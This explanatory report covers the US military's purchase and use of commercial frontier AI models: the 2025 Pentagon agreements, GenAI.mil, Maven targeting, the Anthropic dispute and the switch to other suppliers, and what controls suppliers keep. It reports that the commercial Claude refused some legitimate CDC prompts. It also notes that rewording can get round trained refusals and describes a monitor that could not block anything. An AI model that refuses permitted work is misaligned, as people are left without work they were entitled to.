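# Military use of commercial frontier AI and the oversight of government demands on its suppliers

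## What are frontier models, and how did armed forces come to buy them?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Most are large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Private companies build them mainly to sell to businesses and the public, but armed forces also became serious customers from about 2024. Among these military buyers, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) has the fullest public record. Its best-known suppliers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

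Two concerns recur in the debate over these purchases. One is that a state needs to know what the strongest AI tools can do, because its adversaries will have them. The other is that no government should use such tools against its own population unchecked. These concerns are compatible, and many people hold both, but a contract or law that addresses only one can easily make the other worse.

### Where abilities and refusals come from

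A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and estimates what text should come next. Engineers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. They feed it a passage from a book or a web page, have it predict the next word or piece of a word, and use an algorithm to adjust every number slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. They repeat this across trillions of words. The network picks up French grammar and the layout of a maintenance manual without anyone programming them in, because both improve its predictions. A network that predicts well enough can translate, summarise and write computer code.

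This also explains the best-known weakness of language models. Text that sounds right is usually but not always correct, so a model sometimes produces fluent falsehoods, which engineers call hallucinations. Companies now also train models extensively on problems with checkable answers, such as writing programs that must pass a test. This has made the models far better at reasoning, but they still hallucinate.

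Models learn to refuse requests in later training. After the guessing stage, a network will continue almost any text, including a recipe for a nerve agent. So the company trains it again on example conversations and on ratings of its answers by people or other models, making highly rated answers more likely. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to the nerve agent recipe, the model starts to decline such requests more often. Refusal is therefore a trained tendency and doesn't rely on a list of forbidden topics. Clever rewording sometimes gets round it, and it sometimes blocks harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a bomb disposal officer's question about explosives. More training can weaken or remove it. Many companies also run separate filters that scan the model's inputs and outputs.

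A usage policy is the supplier's written rules on what customers may do with the model, and the contract makes those rules binding. A model may still carry out a task that the policy forbids, or refuse one that the policy allows.

### Why the Pentagon shops for these models

For much of the last century, governments expected the most advanced military technology to come from their own laboratories or from contractors working to their orders. Frontier models came instead from companies that fund their work with investors' money and sales to civilian customers. Building one takes enormous data centres, full of specialised chips, and researchers drawn from a fairly small pool. By January 2024 Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The Pentagon's four headline agreements of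 2025 add up to $800 million at most, about a sixteenth of that. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) describes a NATO research group on language models that has the job of following advances "mainly in the private sector" and finding military uses for them. The paper also cites commentators who think armed forces should build their own models instead, partly to protect sensitive information.

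Buying a language model differs from most arms purchases, and may not count as one. When a defence ministry orders a missile, it writes a specification, the contractor builds to it, and engineers test-fire the result. The design then stays much the same for years. A missile also has one purpose, so arguments about its use concern when to fire it and at whom. The same language model can tidy up a supply report for one user and sort through intercepted messages for another, and the supplier built it without either user specifically in mind. Controls based on product type, such as export controls on weapons, are therefore hard to apply to language models.

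Ordinary office software is also general-purpose, but it is more predictable than a language model. A spreadsheet gives the same answer to the same sum every time, and if it doesn't, a programmer can find the faulty line of code. A language model has no such line, only those billions of numbers, and most products also choose among likely next words with some deliberate randomness. Johansson and Riihonen saw the effect when they questioned Microsoft's Copilot assistant about military uses of language models. They asked what kinds of material it could usefully summarise, and it listed manuals, briefings and reports. When they asked the same question on another day, the list also included field exercises and virtual reality simulations. They found that Copilot did well when they gave it documents to summarise, but rather worse when the conversation moved to complex scenarios.

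Their Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model with data up to October 2023, so its reasoning is a poor guide to that of current models. The inconsistency is harder to dismiss because it follows from how the products work. Suppliers also release new versions every few months, so by the time the military has carefully tested a model, users may have moved to a newer one. Suppliers can't fill this gap in testing by themselves. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Google DeepMind researcher who saw "huge risks" in handing over general-purpose models that the company had neither trained nor evaluated for surveillance or weapons.

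Some suppliers adapt the product. Anthropic built a separate line, Claude Gov, for national security customers. In 2025 it said it would also fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data, which means giving a finished model some extra training on the customer's own material. The underlying model is still a commercial one.

### From the Maven protest to a change of rules

The first major dispute over this kind of work predates chatbots. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to interpret drone video, and Google became a partner. The project used image recognition, a much narrower technology than a language model, but better analysis of drone footage could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. In April 2018 The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed a protest letter asking Google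 to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". The count soon passed 4,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

They got a good part of what they wanted. Google decided not to renew the contract, and days later, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* recounted, it published a set of AI principles. Google ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", but said in the same document that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. This distinction was easier to maintain in 2018, when a company could look at a project and see roughly what it was for.

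OpenAI started with a stricter usage policy, which until 10 January 2024 banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the policy page without announcing the change and removed the phrase "military and warfare". The new policy still barred customers from using the service to harm people or to develop or use weapons. A spokesperson told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted clearer, more universal rules and room to discuss national security projects, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

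Critics thought the new wording allowed much more than cybersecurity. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, pointed out that much military activity is lawful, so a policy based on compliance with the law offers less protection than one that explicitly forbids warfare. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, argued that a ban on weapons alone would leave OpenAI free to support the command systems around them. That objection is fair, but the old ban may not have restrained much in practice, since OpenAI had earlier declined to tell the same outlet whether it would enforce it.

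In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to offer its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies. The models ran inside Palantir's platform on a system rated Impact Level 6. DW, the German broadcaster, describes networks at this level as approved for information up to "secret". These classified networks are cut off from the public internet, and the supplier can see little of what happens on them. In their joint announcement, Anthropic and Palantir listed uses such as finding patterns in large amounts of data, reviewing documents and helping officials with urgent decisions, while leaving the decisions to the officials.

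Few companies hold the accreditation to run such systems. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that this gave an advantage to firms that already knew the government's contracting rules. The arrangement also put a middleman between the company that trained the model and the people using it. Meta's Llama, a model whose weights (the trained numbers) anyone can download, also reached the defence market through a contractor, Scale AI, which called its version Defense Llama.

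On 4 February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that this came weeks after Google's chief executive had attended President Trump's inauguration. Google's *Responsible AI* explained the change by saying that AI had become a "general-purpose technology" and that democracies should lead in a global competition over it. Google kept a commitment to international law and human rights, but it replaced the flat exclusions with a promise to weigh benefits against risks case by case. It would also consider whether a customer wanted custom-built or widely available technology, a test that will tend to favour the sale when a company sells one model to everybody.

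By then no large protest stood in the way. When Google employees organised against a new Pentagon deal in 2026, around a thousand signed their letter and management held firm. Nolan reports that layoffs and the closing of internal mailing lists had made staff much harder to organise than in 2018. The history shows that a published policy does little to bind the company that wrote it unless someone else can enforce it through a contract or a law. It doesn't prove that commercial interest drove each of these policy changes, and the companies gave other reasons.

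### The July 2025 agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI's agreement had already been public for a month. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps, such as searching files and then drafting a report, with less human prompting than a chatbot needs. The Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support (Albon, 2025). Commercial models were already reaching military users by other routes, including the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own portal for everyday staff use, followed in December.

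The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) values OpenAI's agreement at $200 million but records only $1,999,998, or one per cent, as committed at the time of award. Anthropic's agreement opened with the same sum, according to HigherGov, a company that compiles federal procurement records. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* still showed about $2 million for OpenAI, although the end date had moved to June 2027. Breaking Defense (2025) had warned from the start that the full $800 million depended on the Pentagon taking up all its options. These figures do not measure total military spending on the models, because purchases through Palantir or other resellers would appear elsewhere.

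All four companies were dealing with an office that wanted to move fast, and the legal form suited it. OpenAI and Anthropic received prototype "other transaction" agreements, a name that tells the reader only that these are something other than standard procurement contracts. A normal federal contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a thick rulebook with standard clauses on matters such as costs and audits. In a prototype agreement, officials and the company negotiate the terms from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper". (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.)

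Congress first allowed such deals in 1989, for DARPA's research, and later extended them to the whole department and to prototypes and production. It wanted to attract firms that found ordinary defence contracting too slow, worried about losing their intellectual property, or did not want to set up a special accounting system for one customer. The legal term for these firms is "nontraditional" defence contractors, and the category is broad enough that GAO lists Microsoft in it.

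*Prototype Other Transactions*, from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, explains that the legal definition of a prototype covers a new application of commercial technology for defence purposes. A chatbot that already has millions of users can therefore qualify. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, observes that officials want to use these agreements for commercial products generally, but the statutes still tie them to research or prototypes. One option it raises is for Congress to widen the law.

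Several ordinary rules fall away under a prototype agreement:

| Matter | Ordinary contract | Prototype agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Largely standard clauses | Negotiated case by case |
| Competition | Required by statute, with exceptions | Expected where practicable, but the competition statute does not apply |
| Cost accounting | Special standards can apply | Generally lighter, and OpenAI's agreement is exempt |
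| Buying more afterwards | Usually a new competition | Possible without one, if the prototype was competed and succeeded |

The last row matters most commercially. A company that wins an openly competed prototype can move to large-scale production without competing again, if the original agreement allowed for it and an official certifies that the prototype succeeded. According to DAU, success can include an unexpected result that is good enough to justify going ahead. Congress gets advance notice only of transactions above $500 million, and officials value each one separately, so four agreements of $200 million each don't require notice.

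The method is proper, and the Pentagon uses it widely. Spending through it rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, and in March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made it the default for the department's main software-buying process. In GAO's view, though, the method weakens accountability and transparency. GAO found that the Pentagon could not tell how many prototypes had led to production, because it did not systematically track those that moved to standard contracts. For ten of the eighteen weapon systems GAO examined, officials planned to switch to a standard contract for production, partly to see more clearly what they were paying for.

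When an agreement for a language model is drafted from a blank sheet, the permitted uses are also negotiable. The agreement can include the supplier's usage policy in full, include it with changes, or omit it. In 2026, negotiations over permitted uses broke down publicly when Anthropic refused a demand to allow "any lawful use" of Claude.

### Capability, access and purpose

Arguments about such deals often run together three decisions that different people make by different means.

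The supplier mostly determines what the model can do when training it, though a customer may pay for extra training or ask for looser filters. Access depends on the supplier's willingness to sell, the accreditation of the system the model runs on, and whoever hands out the accounts. Law, contracts, usage policies and military orders govern what users may do with the model.

Separating questions of capability and access from questions of purpose resolves some apparent contradictions. A person can want the Pentagon to have the strongest models available, so that it learns what an adversary could do with them, and still object to an intelligence agency using the same models to analyze the phone records of its own country's citizens.

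The decisions affect one another in practice. If a contract permits a use that the model has been trained to refuse, the permission has little effect until someone changes the model. A supplier that forbids a use but cannot monitor the classified network where the model runs may never learn that a customer has used the model that way anyway.

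## How is a commercial model used inside the US military?

The US military accesses commercial language models in two main ways. Staff doing unclassified work use GenAI.mil, a portal that works much like an ordinary chatbot. Analysts and planners on classified networks use the models through cloud providers or inside other software, especially Palantir's Maven Smart System. Officials talk freely about the portal but say much less about what the models do inside Maven, where a mistake could kill someone.

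### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and officials said ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would follow. The dispute over permitted uses kept Claude off the platform. The Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). ChatGPT arrived nearly two months after the early July date reported in Kelley and Konkel's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026).

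All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive information that is neither public nor classified. A user could upload an unreleased budget paper, but not a secret intelligence report. The military version of ChatGPT also lets people set up "custom GPTs", chatbots with standing instructions for a recurring job such as filling in travel forms. Officials have boasted of using the portal to write reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). Congress relies on such reports to oversee the department, and a hallucinated figure could mislead lawmakers.

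James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's three million staff had used the portal, and that about half a million used it nearly every day. He said only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, mostly with models built in-house. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reported those figures, and a day later *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher one. The portal can't have had more than 2 million users in one week and only 1.7 million in total, so Mazol's total was probably out of date. Neither number measures whether the portal improved anyone's work.

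An official quoted anonymously in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) was unimpressed with GenAI.mil, where they could not build agents, connect the model to an email inbox or call it from other programs. The same official pays for Claude at home and gets through four hours of government work there in 20 minutes. Yet Harper mentions a senior official's claim that staff had created 100,000 agents on the portal, and in July a GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them. The two officials may mean different things by "agent", which can refer to a chatbot with saved instructions or to a program that opens files and sends messages by itself. The first official's complaint fits the latter, but the public accounts don't establish which meaning each official intended.

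### The classified route

Claude was the first commercial frontier model available on the classified networks, through Palantir and Amazon Web Services. In March 2026, the US government also began using OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*.

Broader agreements for classified networks followed in May. DW lists seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (whose AI division makes Grok) and Reflection, a start-up that builds open models. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle. Some of these companies train models, while others mainly supply chips and data centres. Mazol has said the Pentagon will extend frontier models to its secret and top secret networks, and to its even more closely guarded "special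 access programs".

The best-known operational use of such models is in Maven, which combines intelligence and other data from many separate systems for commanders and speeds up targeting. Mazol told a conference that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). A language model is only one component. Maven would still combine data and help manage targets without one, so evidence that the military used Maven for a task doesn't show that it used a language model for it.

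### Following one question through Maven

Take an invented example. An analyst wants to know which air defence units near a certain port have moved in the past two days.

An analyst types a question, much as on a commercial chatbot. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described this arrangement in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* (March 2026). She said Claude sat "on top" of existing software, appeared only in certain places on the classified network, and behaved more like a chatbot than an agent that acts alone. Her account predates the newer models, which may have more autonomy.

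Next, the system has to find the data. A language model learned from text that engineers collected months earlier, so it has no information about last night's events unless other software fetches the relevant records and gives them to it. Scientific American describes Claude drawing on enormous data pipelines to turn unstructured information into readable intelligence. For our analyst, that might mean intercepted messages and written reports from the past two days. Which databases the model could reach, and how the software chose records from them, is unconfirmed. This matters because a summary that leaves out half the reports can read as smoothly as a complete one.

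The model then writes an answer, for example that two launchers left the eastern site on Tuesday night. Kahn's account supports this much. McNamee reports in Capital Brief that The Washington Post's sources went further, saying that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was providing real-time targeting and ranking targets by priority in Iran. It is unconfirmed whether Claude itself ranked the targets. Another part of Maven may have done so, with Claude only summarising the material behind the list.

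The analyst reads the reply on a screen that neither Kahn nor the officials who praise Maven describe in any detail. It is unconfirmed whether each statement links to the report it came from, or whether the display warns of conflicting evidence. An analyst has a fair chance of catching a launcher that the model invented if they can open the original report, but very little to go on if they see only the model's paragraph.

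If a model's answer leads towards a strike, somebody has to approve the strike. According to Kahn, Claude had no connection to "effectors", so it could not trigger a weapon. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, also denies that AI picks the targets. It is unconfirmed who signs off on a target that began with a model's answer, and what that person checks first.

Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours, Stan reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026). Assuming 40-hour weeks, that cuts the planning time per strike from about four hours to about 14 seconds. Sankar is selling the software. Planning a strike is also different from approving it, so other people may still spend far longer on each target. If they don't, a rule that a human makes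 the final decision offers much less protection than it appears to.

### Venezuela and Iran

The evidence that US forces used Claude in Venezuela is thin. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that they had used it through Palantir in the January raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro. The reporting did not establish what they used it for.

There is much more reporting on the war with Iran, though officials have confirmed less than the headlines suggest. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said on the record that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, but he did not name a language model. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) comes closer to official confirmation that Claude was involved. It reports Stanley as saying that the Pentagon would need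 more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products "currently being used" in operations in Iran. But the sentence is a paraphrase, so the detail about Iran may be Bloomberg's own.

The remaining evidence comes from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's models for tasks including "target identification", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). CBS News also had sources on Claude's use in the Iran war, according to *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). Because several newsrooms agree, it is hard to doubt that the military used Claude in the campaign, but exactly what Claude did is much less clear. For example, people could disagree about whether summarizing reports on a suspected missile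 site for an analyst counts as target identification.

President Trump's order, which such headlines call a "ban", gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, so using it in March did not in itself breach the order. Practice also varied between services. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. Anthropic seems to have known little about how the military was using Claude. When Bloomberg News asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

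### What the companies agreed to do

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of documents about the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in 2025. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. These prototypes became the basis for the tools the Pentagon now runs on classified networks.

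An information sharing provision in all four agreements also lets the Pentagon give the companies test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies advise on those plans and brief officials on how well their models perform and what they expect to build next. Google's agreement includes briefings on how adversaries use AI and seminars on using it responsibly. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies also join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which are discussion games about imagined crises.

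The Pentagon hoped this exchange would help refine frontier models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and warfare, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. The papers describe unusually close cooperation, but they give less support to the claim about what the work was for. "Autonomous systems" is a broad term that could include a drone carrying supplies, and the government blacked out the descriptions of items it added later.

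The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". This is consistent with the argument that a state must know what the strongest tools can do, since the people who build a model often learn of its new abilities first. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that the companies have a conflict of interest and that their forecasts so far have contained little evidence, and she would prefer independent assessments. The Pentagon could ask for both, since a company's forecast would be more useful if someone else had tested it.

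An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, brings the company closer to operations by placing its engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its models. Some will work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but that may mean little because The Intercept is still waiting for those companies' classified network agreements. Two other documents contain a request for OpenAI to minimise refusals, though OpenAI and the Pentagon describe them as drafts that the government released by mistake.

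### Replacing Claude

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks with Anthropic, recalled warning Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about this dependence and called it a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders. In mid-February, a senior official was already considering a break with the company but admitted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that it would require "an orderly replacement". Trump issued the removal order about two weeks later.

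A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was "simple". But staff then had to disconnect Claude from each tool that used it, and every replacement needed a security review before it could be used on a classified system. Even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months", according to Kahn. She also worried about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. Analysts had learned by trial and error where Claude tended to go wrong. After a switch, they might keep looking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's.

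On 10 September, after the six months had run out, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, that Maven had switched "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In October, Stan reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Sankar said the change had no operational impact, and that the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

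Michael said Maven users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He and Sankar both had an interest in the switch looking like a success, and neither offered test results. The military can evidently leave a supplier in about seven months, even when it is at war for part of that time. It is unclear whether its analysts made more mistakes during the switch.

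Michael now calls it a mistake to have relied on one model, whatever one thinks of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors. He is right, and the same reasoning applies to a supplier that goes bankrupt or has a long outage. When only Claude had clearance, Anthropic had real bargaining power when it refused. Once four or five companies can do the job, the Pentagon can drop one that objects to a particular use and rely on the others. This makes the military less vulnerable to a supplier's decisions, but it also leaves suppliers less able to restrain the military.

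Some of the dependence has moved to Palantir. Sankar said that people who build applications on its platform choose their own models, and that the freedom to switch is driving the company's commercial growth. The Pentagon could replace Claude inside Maven fairly quickly because Maven itself stayed in place. Replacing Maven would take much more work. It has taken over from "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems, according to the AI chief in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Its contract ceiling exceeds $1 billion, and in March the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defense budget.

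Computing power is another constraint. Mazol said the department can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data, so he wants Congress to fund data centres that the government would own and contractors would run. Stanley said it scared him that "AI is getting put into everything", mainly because there isn't enough computing capacity for everyday use. He wants staff to use smaller models where those are good enough.

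The rollout has continued since the switch. Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026) reports that an expansion of Maven licences across the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a trial in which AI will help manage how the department classifies and declassifies documents.

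Finding out who is in charge has become harder. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and Stanley's office became the Super Intelligence Office. Its redesigned website names only Stanley and his deputy. An anonymous source said that the army colonel who had directed the Maven programme no longer held the job. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who now directs it, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

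## What can a supplier still control after the military has the model?

Once a model is running on a classified network, its supplier has little control over it. Anthropic could not see what military users typed into Claude, change the model's answers or switch it off. OpenAI negotiated a different arrangement and says it can check for misuse, though the public can't read the oversight section of its agreement. Both companies had most of their influence earlier, when they trained their models and negotiated their contracts.

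### Training, filters and contract terms

A supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests, run filters or monitoring around it, and limit its use by contract. Anthropic's 2026 lawsuit against the Pentagon put on record how these controls worked for Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account, most of which neither side disputed.

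Trained refusals stay in the model even when it runs on a network that the supplier can't reach. They work best on requests that are obviously dangerous. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), for instance, Anthropic stops Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains it on a "constitution" of general principles such as respect for privacy. Refusals work much less well when the legality of a request depends on facts outside the conversation. If an analyst asks for a summary of a month's phone locations, the model can't tell whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to people in Ohio unless someone includes that in the prompt.

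Anthropic can't adjust these refusals after handing the model over. A delivered Claude model stays the same until someone replaces it with a newly trained one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new model before approving it, using prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The arrangement protects the military from a supplier that might tamper with a model during an operation, but it also prevents Anthropic from quickly repairing the classified copy if the company discovers a dangerous flaw.

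Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, had warned of that kind of tampering. The government later backed away from most of this argument because Anthropic had no access to the delivered model. But in a separate case, an appeals court held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block authorised tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). That fear makes most sense for future models, because the supplier decides how they will behave and a military that wants the best tools will keep needing them. Testing gives the Pentagon some protection, but testers can miss things.

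Filters can block or flag requests that the model's training fails to stop, and monitoring can detect suspicious patterns across conversations that look innocent individually. The supplier of a public chatbot runs the filters, sees the alerts and can change the settings quickly, but on a classified network all of this depends on what the customer allows. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. An inspector with access to the network might still find a record of these scores useful.

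Contract terms can cover purposes that no filter would detect, but they can't physically stop anyone. The court described Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic would have had to learn of a breach from a contractor, the press or the Pentagon. Both sides normally have to agree to change a contract, although a large customer can threaten to switch suppliers.

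The wording also has to be precise. A commentator in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, liked that Anthropic was trying to draw lines but doubted that anyone could easily work out what they meant. Anthropic's ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" plainly covers a robot that finds and shoots people by itself, but it is much less clear whether the ban covers a model that ranks targets for an officer who approves each one in a few seconds.

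### How a government version differs

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* describes how Anthropic retrained the model to accept work that the public Claude usually refuses, such as handling classified information. By January 2026, its looser usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare that later led to the dispute.

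Some government customers use the same model as commercial customers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. The District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the CDC thought Anthropic had been malicious or even negligent.

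For other suppliers, the differences are harder to establish. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT on GenAI.mil went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work. According to Built In, a technology news site, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to "lift all guardrails" for government users on unclassified systems. That may describe the contract terms better than the models. OpenAI says that, at least for classified use, it does not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training.

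### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. It published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that observers suspected OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker, or even ineffective, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just refused Anthropic similar limits.

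The contract language is narrower than the red lines. It starts by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Hegseth had ordered officials in January to put a clause allowing any lawful use into every contract for AI services, so OpenAI had little room to avoid it. The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. This clause forbids nothing where no such rule exists, and the Pentagon writes the Department policies itself. The limit on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those for which existing rules require a human's approval.

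On surveillance, the original text committed the Pentagon to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, and with several named laws and orders. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Almost any official programme has some constraint, so it is hard to think of one that would clearly break this rule. Another sentence barred domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other law. That act already restricts the use of troops as police.

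Most of this restates existing law. That has some value, because breaking the law would then also breach the contract, and OpenAI says it could end the agreement over a breach. OpenAI also says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so that the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its rules. The published extracts only partly support this. They date the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to 25 January 2023, but the requirement of human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The "1978" after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is part of the act's name, and Congress has amended the act many times since.

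After a weekend of criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to Michael to rework the contract. He told employees that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement, which had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment stating that the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals, mainly citizens and permanent residents. The most substantial change extended this protection to "commercially acquired" personal information. The first version covered only "private information", which would have left location histories, browsing records and financial data from brokers "up for grabs", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put it. US agencies can often buy such data lawfully, so the contract seems stricter than the law on this point.

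But the word "intentionally" may leave incidental surveillance of Americans outside the ban. Suppose an analyst searches purchased phone data for a foreign agent in Virginia, and the model analyzes the movements of 50,000 Americans in the process. The Pentagon could argue that it intended to watch only the agent. The amendment's second sentence, which begins "For the avoidance of doubt", doesn't settle the question because it prohibits "deliberate" tracking. The amendment also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". A court could read that as stating that the ban is consistent with the law, or as limiting the ban to surveillance that was already illegal.

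OpenAI added that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service. Neither sentence of the published amendment mentions this. OpenAI said in its statement that serving those agencies would need "a new agreement", while Altman described it as "a follow-on modification", which sounds easier to arrange. Axios reported on 3 March, citing its sources, that nobody had formally signed the new language. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines.

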